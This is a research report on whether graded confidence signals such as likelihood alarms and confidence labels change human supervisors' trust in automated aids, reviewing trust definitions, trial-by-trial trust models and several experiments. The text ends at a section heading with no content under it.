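# Do graded confidence signals change supervisors' trust in automation from moment to moment?

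## What is a graded confidence signal, and what counts as a momentary change in trust?

A graded confidence signal is an output from an automated aid that uses a number, or more than two levels, to indicate how likely the aid is to be right on a given occasion. An automated aid is a system that raises alarms or gives recommendations, such as a quality alarm in a chemical plant or a program that advises a doctor on a diagnosis. The signal may consist of the words "warning" and "danger" in place of a single alarm, or of a percentage beside each recommendation. Because aids make mistakes, a person called the supervisor decides each time whether to accept the aid's output, check it or override it. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, treat trust as one of the main influences on this decision. They have looked for displays that help supervisors trust an aid only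 as far as it deserves, and the graded confidence signal is one of these.

### One supervisor, two alarms

Robohub's *Building better trust between humans and machines* (2016) describes a drone simulation in which the supervisor plays a soldier who keeps four drones in level flight and looks for threats in the photographs they send back. She cannot do both at once. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) uses a version in which each trial (one round of the task) lasts ten seconds, the flight controls and the photographs are on separate displays, and switching between them takes half a second. A detector also scans the photographs. If it finds a person, a red alert appears and a synthetic voice says "Danger"; otherwise it stays silent. An alarm with these two states, on and off, is a binary alarm. When it sounds, she can report the threat at once, or switch displays and look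 for herself while the drones drift.

When a trial's photographs include a person, the alarm either sounds (a hit) or stays silent (a miss). When they don't, it either sounds (a false alarm) or stays silent (a correct rejection). In the experiment by Du and colleagues, the less reliable of the two detectors produced 13 hits, 2 misses, 11 false alarms and 24 correct rejections over 50 trials. Its reliability, the share of trials on which it was right, was 37 out of 50, or 74%. But only 13 of its 24 alerts were real, or 54%, so its reliability overstates how likely a person is to be present when the alarm sounds.

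Signal detection theory, a standard mathematical model of decisions under noise, explains where such counts come from. The aid reduces each set of photographs to a single value, the strength of the evidence that a person is there, and sounds the alarm when that value passes a threshold. Values for sets with and without a person form two overlapping bell curves, the first centred higher, so no threshold separates them cleanly. The sensitivity d′ is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations, and the criterion c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Du and colleagues set d′ at 1.5 and c at −0.25, a fairly low threshold. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, the alarm sounds on Φ(d′/2 − c) = Φ(1.0), or 84%, of trials with a person and Φ(−d′/2 − c) = Φ(−0.5), or 31%, of trials without one. Over 15 trials with a person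 and 35 without, that gives about 13 hits and 11 false alarms. Raising the threshold would remove some false alarms but cause more misses, so reducing both requires a more sensitive detector.

Now suppose the supervisor gets a likelihood alarm, which has three or more levels that stand for different chances of a real event. The detector and its threshold stay the same, but a second, higher threshold divides the alerts into "warning" for moderate evidence and "danger" for strong evidence. The table below uses the real detector's binary counts, but the split between the two alert levels is invented for illustration.

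| Alarm | Output | Person present | Nobody present | Chance of a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | "Danger" | 13 | 11 | 54% |
| Binary | Silence | 2 | 24 | 8% |
| Likelihood | "Danger" | 7 | 1 | 88% |
| Likelihood | "Warning" | 6 | 10 | 38% |
| Likelihood | Silence | 2 | 24 | 8% |

The second threshold doesn't catch anyone the first one missed. There are still 24 alerts, 13 of them real, and 2 misses. But the supervisor can now distinguish the eight alerts that are nearly all real from the sixteen that are mostly false, and use her half-seconds accordingly.

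Laboratory systems follow the same pattern. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014) compared three alarm systems in an experiment with a simulated chemical plant. One group had a binary alarm that produced 68 alerts in 100 trials, 43% of them real. A second group saw the same 68 alerts split into 16 red alarms, 88% of them real, and 52 yellow warnings, 29% of them real. The third group's system split those 52 warnings into 18 amber ones, 50% of them real, and 34 yellow ones, 18% of them real.

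### The problem that likelihood alarms were meant to solve

Designers often set the first threshold low because in a high-risk industry a missed event can do far more harm than a needless alert. This produces many false alarms, and after enough of them supervisors lose trust in the alarm and start to neglect it. Researchers call this the cry wolf effect, after *Cry Wolf* (Breznitz, 1984), a book on the psychology of false alarms. According to Wiczorek and colleagues, people tend to respond slowly, or not at all, once fewer than half of the alerts are real. In their study, participants with a binary alarm acted on only 38 of the 68 alerts.

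Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed the likelihood alarm in 1988 as a way round this. Their evidence was thin. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) point out in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* that the study had four participants and that the advantage over a binary alarm appeared only under high workload. But the idea lasted, and two different arguments now support it.

One argument for likelihood alarms concerns attention. Sorkin and his co-authors expected supervisors to act directly on high-likelihood alerts and check only the doubtful ones, which would leave more time for other work. The other argument, made by Wiczorek and Manzey, concerns trust. A false alarm looks like a system error, but a false warning need not, because a warning means only that there might be an event. A likelihood alarm turns most false alarms into false warnings, so supervisors should count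 fewer errors and keep more of their trust. The argument from attention does not require trust to change, since a supervisor could treat "danger" and "warning" differently on every trial without changing her opinion of the detector.

Some similar displays fall outside the definition. Many collision alerts are graded by urgency. They give a warning first, then an alarm if the driver does nothing and the time to impact shrinks. A likelihood alarm gives either a warning or an alarm straight away, depending on the strength of the evidence. The two are often confused, and Robohub describes likelihood alarms as conveying both confidence and urgency. A fixed statement of reliability also falls outside the definition. In the experiment by Du and colleagues, one group saw the detector's overall success rate, 74% or 90%, on the screen throughout a block of 50 trials. That number may affect how much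 people trust the detector, but it doesn't distinguish one trial from the next.

A confidence signal is calibrated if its stated levels match how often the aid is right at each level. For example, recommendations marked 90% should be right nine times in ten. Calibration is harder to judge when the levels are words, because a word like "warning" doesn't stand for an agreed percentage. Supervisors have to learn how often a "warning" is right, and experimenters differ in how much help they give. Wiczorek and colleagues let participants practise on 100 containers, with a sound after each wrong decision, and then told them the true percentages. Wiczorek and Manzey relied on a practice block of 60 trials.

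Confidence signals are one kind of transparency, meaning information about what an aid is doing, why, or how well. A diagram of how the detector works would also be transparency, but a supervisor could not use it to decide which of today's alerts to doubt.

### Trust is an attitude; compliance and reliance are behaviour

Of the many definitions of trust in this literature, this report uses the one from Lee and See (2004), *Trust in automation*, a review of research on trust between people and trust in machines. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Too much trust is dangerous, and they cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew followed a faulty navigation system off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. People can also waste useful automation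 by trusting it too little, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and place it in the middle of a sequence borrowed from social psychology. Beliefs about the aid shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Workload, time pressure and the supervisor's confidence in her own skill enter this sequence after trust has formed, so a supervisor may trust an aid fully and still have no time to switch it on. The main rival definition, by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman in 1995, makes trust a willingness to be vulnerable, which is closer to an intention. *Trust Us*, a conference paper on trust in AI, reconciles the two definitions by treating the intention as the result of weighing the attitude against perceived risk.

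Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, introduced two terms for people's behaviour in response to a warning system. Compliance is acting on an alarm or recommendation. Reliance is taking no action, and not checking, when the aid is silent. In principle, compliance should depend on how often alerts are correct, and reliance on how often silence means there is no hazard. In practice, the two are less separate. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning*, asked 60 students to find the digit 3 in blurred images after a red cue (threat) or a green cue (no threat). The students followed the red cue to much the same degree whether the green cue was right 75% or 95% of the time. However, their use of the green cue depended on the red cue's accuracy. When the red cue was right only 75%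 of the time, they made no measurable use of the green cue, even though it was right 90% of the time.

Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler (2014), in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, call compliance and reliance "separate, but related, forms of trust". This usage is common, but it is a problem for the present question. If these behaviours are forms of trust, then by definition a signal cannot change them without changing trust.

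There is also direct evidence that compliance can be a poor measure of trust. Wiczorek and Manzey gave some users of a binary alarm a button that displayed the raw data behind each alert, and gave others no way to check. Those without the button acted on about 70% of the alarms, while those with it acted directly on 1% and checked 92%. Yet participants who could check rated their trust higher than those who could not. Measured compliance also depends on what a study counts. Du and colleagues count compliance only when the supervisor reports a threat without looking at the photographs, whereas a study with no option to check has to count every response to an alarm.

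### Trust in what?

A supervisor who sees "warning" on her screen can trust or distrust three things. She can trust this recommendation, meaning she expects a person to be in these photographs. She can trust the detector in general, as equipment worth having. And she can trust the confidence signal, meaning she believes the odds really differ between "warning" and "danger". Lee and See allow for such distinctions because they say the focus of trust may be a whole system or one mode of one controller, but they wrote about the parts of a machine, not single outputs.

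Trust in the signal and trust in the detector can move in opposite directions on the same trial. Suppose the detector gives a warning and the photographs turn out to be empty. The supervisor had little trust in that alert, and she was right. Her trust in the signal may well rise, since a warning is supposed to mark a less certain alert. Her trust in the detector might fall because it raised an alert over nothing, or hold steady because the alert was marked as uncertain. A false "danger" alert gives her more reason to doubt the signal, but a single one is weak evidence, since one in eight is false in the invented example even when everything works as designed.

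Most rating scales measure only one of the three. Du and colleagues had participants mark their trust in the detector on a line from none to absolute, and Wiczorek and Manzey asked about the entire alarm system. A participant could give the same answer to either question every time, even if her trust in individual alerts differed widely between "warning" and "danger".

### What a momentary change is

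Lee and See use the term temporal specificity for how closely trust follows changes in an aid's capability over time. High temporal specificity means that trust reflects moment-to-moment fluctuations in capability, and low means that it reflects only long-term shifts. A graded confidence signal gives people the information they would need to adjust their trust from moment to moment. For a long time, most studies could not show whether people use it that way, because they measured trust only once, with a questionnaire at the end of the session. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, call this the snapshot view and point out that two people who give the same rating at a given moment may have had very different changes in trust before it.

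Their alternative was to ask after every trial. Seventy-five participants tried to recognise pictures with the help of an automated aid, over 40 trials, and after each one rated their trust in the aid on a line that the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100. The trust adjustment is the difference between neighbouring ratings:

Trust adjustment(i) = Trust(i) − Trust(i − 1), for i = 2, 3, …, 40

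This gives 39 adjustments per person. The rating came after participants had learned whether their final answer was correct, so each adjustment covers everything that happened since the last rating, including the aid's recommendation and the result. For a study of confidence signals that is a limitation. Let Before(i) be a rating that the supervisor gives once she has seen the signal on trial i but does not yet know the result. The adjustment then has two parts:

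Trust adjustment(i) = [Before(i) − Trust(i − 1)] + [Trust(i) − Before(i)]

Only the first bracket is a response to the signal alone. In an invented example, a supervisor's trust might start at 60, rise to 70 on seeing "danger", and drop to 55 when the photographs turn out to be empty. A single rating at the end of the trial would show the net loss of 5 but not the gain of 10 followed by the loss of 15.

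### Four claims that the evidence may support separately

The question of whether graded confidence signals change trust from moment to moment therefore covers several claims, and a study can support one without providing evidence about the others.

- The signal changes trust before the supervisor learns the result. She trusts more on seeing "danger" than on seeing "warning", whatever happens next.
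- The signal changes how far trust moves after the result. A false "danger", for instance, might cost more trust than a false "warning".
- The signal changes the average level of trust over a session, compared with a binary alarm or no signal.
- The signal changes behaviour while trust stays put.

To test whether trust changes before the result, researchers need a rating in the middle of the trial, or some substitute for one. To measure how much trust changes after the result, they need ratings on every trial, sorted by what the signal was and whether the aid was right. For the session average, they can use the area under the trust curve, which summarizes all the ratings. Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Effects of User Experience and System Transparency on Trust in Automation*, preferred this measure to a single questionnaire at the end. However, a difference in the session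 average is weak evidence about momentary changes. Supervisors who like a three-level display from the start will show higher trust throughout, even if they don't respond to any particular signal. Large rises and falls in trust may also cancel out and leave the average unchanged.

The claim about behaviour is the hardest to establish, because it requires showing that trust did not change. For example, Du and colleagues found that the type of percentage displayed changed how often people left a silent detector unchecked but made no significant difference to their trust ratings. They suggest that a single rating line may have been too coarse to register a difference. They also asked for a rating only after every fifth trial, and told participants to base it on all the trials so far, an instruction that makes momentary changes harder to detect.

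## How does trust move from trial to trial when no confidence is shown?

Supervisors' trust ratings rise after an aid succeeds and fall after it fails, even when the aid doesn't show how confident it is. A change in trust during an experiment with a graded confidence signal is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much trust would have changed anyway. Most studies agree on the direction of these trial-to-trial changes but agree less on their size, and one recent experiment found hardly any change.

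### The pasteurisation plant

John Lee and Neville Moray published the best-known early record of trust from trial to trial in 1992. Their participants ran a simulated plant for pasteurising orange juice and could set each of its two pumps and its heater to automatic or manual control. Over three days, participants completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental ones, rating their trust on a ten-point scale after each. On trials 26 and 40, the experimenters made a pump respond inaccurately. As Yang and colleagues describe the results, trust rose slightly while the pump was reliable and fell a lot after each fault.

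Lee and Moray then looked for an equation that would reproduce the ratings. They began with an ordinary regression in which trust depended on how well the plant was performing and on whether there was a fault. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, point out that this version had no memory, since it left out earlier trust, earlier faults and earlier performance. The second version added all three from the trial before. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, a US Air Force report that adapts the equation to fighter cockpits, give the fitted numbers:

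Trust(t) = 0.570 Trust(t − 1) − 0.740 Fault(t) + 0.296 Fault(t − 1) + 0.062 Performance(t) − 0.013 Performance(t − 1)

Trust ranges from 1 to 10 and performance from 0 to 100. The fault term is zero when the pump works, and otherwise a code from 1 to 4 for errors of 15% to 35%. The first term adds a little over half of the previous trust rating to the current one. A fault lowers trust on the same trial, and the positive term restores part of the loss on the next trial.

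If performance stays at 80 and no faults occur, trust settles at 9.1. One fault of the largest size lowers it to 6.2, and over the next three trials it recovers to 8.6, 8.8 and 8.9. In a real plant the fault would also lower performance, so trust would drop further. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), a dissertation on four experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant, likewise found that the effects of a fault spread over several trials.

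Moray later told Raeth and Reising that going back two or three trials did not improve the equation's fit. Older faults could still affect trust, because the previous rating already reflects everything before it in compressed form. A model with one trial of memory can therefore carry a fault's effect forward for some time.

Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that the equation doesn't explain why trust should be a simple weighted sum, and that it needs measures of performance and faults specific to this plant. It can also give values above the top of the scale. With performance steady at 90, trust settles at 10.3 out of 10. For the study of alarms, the bigger problem is that there were only two faults in 50 trials. A supervisor with an ordinary alarm sees far more mistakes than that, and might get used to them.

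### Forty recommendations, up to twelve of them wrong

In their picture-recognition experiment, Yang and colleagues therefore had the aid make mistakes far more often. Each participant first looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each, then spent four minutes writing what they knew about four famous people, a filler task meant to keep them from remembering the pictures too well. On each of the 40 trials, the participant saw two pictures, picked the one they remembered, and marked how certain they were. The aid then recommended left or right. The participant made a final choice, received feedback, and rated their trust.

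The aid was right on 70%, 80% or 90% of trials, depending on the group. Participants knew that it was imperfect, but the researchers did not tell them how often it would be wrong. On every trial, participants rated their own confidence, while the aid gave only a recommendation, with no confidence rating. One of the two pictures had to be correct, so the feedback on participants' answers also showed whether the aid had been right.

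The participant's first choice, the aid's recommendation and the final answer could each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Yang and colleagues dropped two of them as too rare. Only one participant ever reached the right answer after both they and the aid had got it wrong, and only five abandoned a right answer that the aid had just confirmed. The other six gave these average trust adjustments:

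| First choice | Aid | Final answer | Participants | Mean trust adjustment (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 72 | +1.6 (1.7) |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 71 | +1.9 (1.3) |
| Right | Right | Right | 73 | +1.2 (1.0) |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 68 | −4.2 (4.2) |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 63 | −5.0 (4.6) |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 63 | −3.7 (4.4) |

All six averages differ from zero at p < 0.001. Wrong advice also lowered trust more than right advice raised it. The researchers tested this by comparing trials on which only the aid's correctness differed. When the participant was wrong both times, wrong advice lowered trust by 4.2 points and right advice raised it by 1.6. When the participant was right both times, the figures were 3.7 and 1.2. Earlier studies had found the same asymmetry after one or two failures in a long run of successes, where surprise might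 explain it. This study found it even when the aid made as many as 12 mistakes in 40 trials. For wrong advice, the standard deviations are about as large as the averages, so some participants lost a great deal of trust after a mistake and others almost none.

The aid's overall reliability did not significantly affect the size of the adjustments, but it had a large effect on final trust. After the last trial, the average rating was 57 in the 70% group, 74 in the 80% group and 82 in the 90% group. Yang and colleagues conclude that this effect accumulates over trials, because a less reliable aid produces more of the trials that lower trust.

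If a typical gain is 1.5 points and a typical loss is 4.3, an aid needs nearly three correct recommendations to make up for one mistake. Trust should then hold steady at a reliability of about 74%, drifting down if the aid is less reliable and up if it is more reliable. But this rough calculation also gives the 90% group a rise of 37 points over 40 trials. Another 40 trials would take almost anyone in that group to the top of the scale, so the steps must get smaller at some point.

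There is some evidence that the pattern extends beyond young adults doing a memory task for a small bonus. Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust*, asked 50 licensed pharmacists to check whether the pills in a vial matched a prescription, with help from an AI system that was right about 79% of the time. The display included a cue to the system's confidence, so the experiment isn't a clean baseline. Still, the pharmacists rated their trust after every trial with the AI, and the pattern was similar. Trust changed by 3.0 points on average after correct predictions and by 15.8 after errors. The changes also shrank with experience, by about 0.4 points for each further error. It is unclear why errors affected the pharmacists' trust so much more than that of the participants in the memory task, because the stakes, the participants and the display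 all differed.

### Outcome bias and the contrast effect

Yang and colleagues suspected that people don't judge an aid purely on its record, and so would respond differently to mistakes of the same kind. They made four predictions based on two known biases, and the results supported two of them.

Outcome bias is the tendency to think worse of a decision when it ends badly. Yang and colleagues illustrate it with a diagnostic system that wrongly advises two patients against a colonoscopy. One insists on having it anyway, and the doctors find and remove dangerous growths. The other doesn't have it and develops cancer. The system made the same mistake both times, but the second patient has more reason to blame it.

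In the experiment, as predicted, trust fell more after wrong advice when the final answer was also wrong (5.0 points against 3.7, p = 0.01). Trust was also predicted to rise more after correct advice when it led to a correct answer, but the gains of 1.9 and 1.6 points did not differ significantly (p = 0.29). Yang and colleagues suggest that people are reluctant to credit a machine for saving them from their own error. That may be so, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result.

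The contrast effect is a shift in judgement caused by something the person has just judged, as when an average job candidate seems better after two poor ones. In this experiment, the comparison was with the participant's own first choice. Good advice raised trust more when the participant had been wrong than when they had been right (1.9 against 1.2, p < 0.001). Bad advice was predicted to lower trust more when the participant had been right. The average drop was larger in that case (5.0 against 4.2), but the difference was only "marginally significant" (p = 0.07), so this prediction also failed by the usual standard of 0.05.

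The experiment with pharmacists by Kim and colleagues provides firmer evidence on this last point. In one condition, the AI sent a message only when it disagreed with the pharmacist's decision. When a pharmacist rightly accepted a vial and the AI wrongly objected, trust fell by 18.1 points. When both wrongly rejected a vial, it fell by only 10.8. But in the first case the AI also interrupted the pharmacist with a request for a second look, so annoyance at the interruption may explain part of the drop.

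Another problem with the result on outcome bias is that participants weren't assigned to the different combinations, which depended on their memory and on whether they took the aid's advice. Participants who started with the right answer ended up wrong if they accepted the aid's wrong advice and stayed right if they rejected it. They were probably more likely to accept it on trials where they trusted the aid more or were less sure of themselves, and trust that starts higher can drop further. Yang and colleagues compared each participant with themselves, which removes stable differences between people but not differences between trials.

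Even so, the finding complicates any test of a graded signal. A supervisor who sees "warning" is more likely to check than one who sees "danger", and checking will usually catch a false alert before it does any harm. If harmless mistakes reduce trust less, a false "warning" will reduce it less than a false "danger" simply because she checked. The signal would then have affected trust through her behaviour, even if she never considered what "warning" implied about the detector. To separate the effect of the signal's meaning from the effect of checking, an experimenter has to compare false warnings and false dangers with the same outcome.

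### A model in which trust settles down

Trust seems to change less from trial to trial as experience builds up. Lee and Moray's equation cannot reproduce this, because in it the same fault lowers trust by the same amount on trial 5 and on trial 95. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a model that can. They wanted it to reflect three findings from earlier experiments: trust depends on trust a moment ago, failures usually change trust more than successes do, and trust stabilises over repeated use of the same aid.

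The model treats trust as a number between 0 and 1 that follows a Beta distribution, a family of curves on that interval whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β. One can think of α as the supervisor's stock of good experience and β as her stock of bad experience. Both start above zero, since people bring expectations with them. After each trial one of the two grows:

- if the aid succeeds, α increases by a success weight wₛ and β stays the same;
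- if the aid fails, β increases by a failure weight w_f and α stays the same.

The predicted trust rating is the mean of the distribution, which is the good share of all experience so far:

Trust = α / (α + β)

Each person has their own two starting values and two weights. Guo and Yang illustrate the model with a success weight of 20 and a failure weight of 50. The table applies these weights to two supervisors who both start with trust of 0.80. The second supervisor has ten times as much experience behind her rating.

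| Starting α and β | Trust | After one success | After one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and 20 | 0.80 | 100/120 = 0.83 | 80/150 = 0.53 |
| 800 and 200 | 0.80 | 820/1,020 = 0.80 | 800/1,050 = 0.76 |

After a single failure, the first supervisor's trust falls by 27 points out of 100 and the second's by 4, even though the failure and the weights are the same. The failure adds 50 units of bad experience for each supervisor, but the first had a stock of only 100 units of experience, while the second had 1,000.

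In the long run the starting values stop mattering. If the aid's reliability is a constant r, then over many trials the supervisor adds r × wₛ to α and (1 − r) × w_f to β on an average trial, and trust approaches

r wₛ / [r wₛ + (1 − r) w_f]

With the same weights, the limit on trust is 18/(18 + 5), or 0.78, for an aid that is 90% reliable. It is 0.62 at 80% reliability and 0.48 at 70%. With equal weights, trust would settle at the aid's reliability. A supervisor who weighs failures more heavily than successes settles below that level, however long she works with the aid.

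A failure can lower trust more than a success raises it even when people weigh the two equally. If D is α + β, a success raises trust by wₛβ / [D(D + wₛ)] and a failure lowers it by w_fα / [D(D + w_f)]. With equal weights, the loss is larger than the gain whenever α is larger than β, that is, whenever trust is above one half. For example, if α is 80, β is 20 and both weights are 20, a success adds about 3 points and a failure takes away about 13. So when a study finds that failures lower trust three times as much as successes raise it, this alone doesn't show that people weigh failures more heavily. Their trust may just have started high, which left more room to fall than to rise.

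Guo and Yang tested the model on data from the 2017 drone study by Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues, using the 39 participants whose detector gave only binary alarms. Each participant rated their trust after each of 100 trials. To predict one person's ratings, Guo and Yang took typical values from the other 38 and adjusted them to that person's first ten ratings and to every tenth rating after that. The average error was 0.072, or about 7 points out of 100. A version of Lee and Moray's equation had an error of 0.101, and a third model, Optimo, had 0.139. Optimo normally uses the supervisor's behaviour as well, but Guo and Yang removed that input to give all three models the same information, so the comparison doesn't test the full version of Optimo. The fitted failure weights were generally larger than the success weights, which suggests that the asymmetry in this group wasn't only an effect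 of trust starting high.

The model does not represent stated confidence. It treats each trial as a success or a failure, so a false "warning" and a false "danger" would each add the same w_f to β. Guo and Yang acknowledge that they assume performance is binary, and suggest that later work might grade it from extremely good to extremely bad. That would grade the result, not how sure the aid was beforehand. To include a confidence signal, the model would need a separate failure weight for each signal level, and perhaps an extra step between the signal and the result.

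A study that compares false "danger" signals with false "warning" signals has to spread both evenly over the session or correct for the trial number. If a false "danger" happens to come early and a false "warning" late, trust may fall by 27 points after the first and 4 after the second, even if the labels themselves have no effect.

### Steady, distrustful and erratic supervisors

The model fitted some of Guo and Yang's participants well and others badly. They used a clustering algorithm to sort participants into three groups with similar prediction errors and average trust. Bayesian decision makers, named after the statistical approach of revising a belief in proportion to the evidence, changed their ratings in line with the aid's performance and gradually settled down. Disbelievers gave very low ratings whatever the aid did. Oscillators' ratings swung up and down by large amounts.

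Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, repeated the study with 130 participants and a less reliable detector. The task was again drone surveillance over 100 trials, but reliability ranged from 62% to 70%. In the 62% condition, only 8 of the 44 alarms were real. After each trial, participants learned whether the detector had been right. They fell into the same three groups: 91 Bayesian decision makers, 25 disbelievers and 14 oscillators. The proportions did not differ significantly between reliability levels.

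The three groups follow partly from the method. Sorting people by average trust and by how badly a model fits them is likely to produce a group with low trust, a group the model fits badly, and a majority with neither trait. Liu, Akash and colleagues (2021), in *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction*, used other features of the ratings and found two groups. Their participants watched recordings of a self-driving car at ten intersections and rated their trust after each one. At some intersections the car braked late and hard. "Confident" participants started with more trust than "skeptical" ones, lost it more slowly when the car braked this way, and had more of it afterwards. Individual differences are large in both experiments, but the analyst chooses the number of groups.

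The groups in Chung and Yang's experiment did behave differently. Disbelievers followed the detector blindly on 18% of trials, compared with 42% for Bayesian decision makers, and checked the photographs on 78% of trials, compared with 51%. The extra checking did not make disbelievers significantly better at finding threats, and it lowered their scores on the flying task. Lee had similarly found that participants in the pasteurisation plant monitored automation more often when they distrusted it.

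Chung and Yang also looked for personality traits that would identify the groups in advance. Disbelievers expected less of automation from the start. Oscillators scored higher on positive mood, extraversion, intellect and belief in distinct gender roles. These results are weak. Seven of the 28 traits differed between the groups at the 0.05 level, where chance alone would produce one or two, but none would remain significant after a standard correction for 28 tests. Chung and Yang then built a decision tree that predicted a person's group from the seven traits with 70% accuracy. Since 70% of the participants were Bayesian decision makers, putting everyone in that group would have been equally accurate, but the tree correctly identified some disbelievers and oscillators.

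The fitted weights from this experiment are more informative than the traits. Averaged over all participants, the failure weight was 2.57 and the success weight 1.64, but most of this familiar asymmetry comes from the disbelievers, whose weights averaged 6.48 for failures and 0.43 for successes. Bayesian decision makers showed the reverse, with 1.88 for failures and 2.21 for successes. With a detector this poor, the typical participant seems to have weighed the two about equally. The Bayesian decision makers' starting values were so high, at 232 and 128, that with their average weights a first success would raise trust by only 0.2 points out of 100, and a first failure would lower it by 0.3.

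The oscillators had starting values under 4 and both weights close to zero. Low values of α and β make the Beta distribution very wide, so the model in effect treats their swings as random scatter around a nearly constant average. They may have been responding to something on each trial that the model leaves out, or moving the slider carelessly, and the size of the swings doesn't show which.

These differences between supervisors could easily distort a study of confidence signals. A disbeliever's trust is already so low that it can hardly fall after a false alert, and the swings in an oscillator's ratings may hide an effect of a few points. In a small experiment, one or two extra disbelievers in one group could create a difference in trust that looks like an effect of the display.

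### When the aid gets better or worse

In the studies so far, the aid's reliability stayed the same throughout the session, apart from the two pump faults and the occasional badly braked intersection. Holland and Neyedli (2025) varied it in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*. Their 80 online participants judged whether an image contained more orange or more blue pixels, which was hard because the split was 51 to 49. An automated assistant recommended an answer, the participant agreed or disagreed, and then the correct answer appeared. Over six blocks of 50 trials, the assistant's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other, changing by ten percentage points per block. Participants rated their agreement with the statement "I can trust the automated system" after every tenth trial.

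Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues had already studied rising and falling reliability over 300 trials of a similar colour task. Holland and Neyedli reasoned that people in earlier work might have failed to track such changes because nobody told them whether their answers were right. They expected trust to rise and fall with reliability if people got feedback on every trial.

Trust did not change significantly from block to block in either group. The group that began with the reliable assistant gave higher trust ratings throughout, and the gap between the groups did not change significantly. But the accuracy of participants' answers followed the assistant's reliability in both groups, which suggests that they kept using its advice.

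This is hard to reconcile with the earlier results. With the typical gains and losses from the memory task, 50 trials at 50% reliability would lower trust by about 70 points, and even a fraction of that should have been visible. The Beta model does not explain it either. Starting from 80 and 20, with weights of 20 for correct recommendations and 50 for mistakes, it predicts that trust in the falling group would reach 0.98 after the first block and then decline, while trust in the rising group would drop to 0.31 and slowly recover. Both groups would end at 0.55, because both had seen 225 correct recommendations and 75 mistakes by then, and the model uses only the totals. However, Guo and Yang built the model for an aid whose ability stays constant.

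Holland and Neyedli suggest that feedback stabilised trust, but their experiment can't confirm this because it had no group without feedback. Their account of the results is also not entirely consistent, since the discussion mentions a decline in trust in both groups that the analysis of the blocks did not detect. Asking for trust ratings only every tenth trial would hide changes from one trial to the next, but not a decline over 50 or 100 trials. Some participants may have hardly moved the slider once they had settled on an answer, which is a known problem with repeated ratings.

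If the result is right, it is an example of what Lee and See call poor resolution, in which a large range of capability corresponds to a small range of trust. It would also mean that first impressions affect trust much more than the models predict. In the last block, the group that started with a perfect assistant was getting advice no better than chance, yet it still trusted the assistant more than the other group trusted one that had become perfect. The same thing could happen in an experiment that compares two displays, where a few alerts that happen to be right or wrong at the start might set the level of trust for the whole session.

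## Do supervisors respond differently when the aid says it is confident?

Supervisors accept more advice, check less of it and decide faster when an aid displays high rather than low confidence. Results from experiments with vehicles, aircraft, alarms and AI predictions are broadly consistent. These experiments provide much less evidence about trust, because in most of them participants reported their trust long after seeing the signal, or not at all. The trial-by-trial ratings from the memory task and the drone simulations don't isolate the signal's effect on trust, because participants gave them after learning the result.

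### Choosing between two uncrewed vehicles

The most detailed evidence comes from *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), in which 131 students chose uncrewed vehicles for a series of simulated missions. Each mission offered two vehicles, and the better one depended on travel time, fuel consumption and how easily outsiders could discover it. The importance of these factors and the conditions along the route, such as rain, varied between missions. An aid called the Recommender proposed one vehicle as Plan A. Participants had 25 seconds to accept it or choose the other vehicle, Plan B, and then learned whether the aid and their own decision had been right.

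There were 200 trials in two blocks of 100, and the Recommender was right on 75% of them. For 67 participants, each recommendation came with a label saying the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The other 64 participants saw no labels. The researchers explained that the labels stood for 90% and 60%, and the labels were calibrated to match. In each block, 45 of the 50 highly confident recommendations were right, as were 30 of the 50 somewhat confident ones. Apart from keeping these proportions, the researchers assigned labels to missions at random, so missions labeled highly confident should have been no easier for a person to solve.

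Participants who saw the labels responded to them as follows:

| Measure | Somewhat confident | Highly confident |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 74% | 64% |
| Time to a correct decision | 12.0 s | 10.3 s |
| Workload rating (1 to 10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| Criterion c | −0.23 | −0.53 |

Sensitivity (d′) measures how well participants tell right recommendations from wrong ones, and a lower criterion (c) means that they agree more readily. High confidence lowered the criterion but did not change sensitivity significantly, so participants accepted more good advice and more bad advice. Every difference except the one in d′ is statistically significant.

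Tatasciore and colleagues expected low confidence to prompt closer scrutiny. Participants did spend 1.7 seconds longer on somewhat confident trials, but they were no better at spotting errors. In one of the two blocks, the screen also showed how the Recommender had calculated each score, so a careful reader could find its mistakes. Even then, sensitivity (d′) was 1.99 for somewhat confident advice and 2.01 for highly confident advice. Participants may have spent the extra time hesitating more than checking.

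### Why the two groups looked the same

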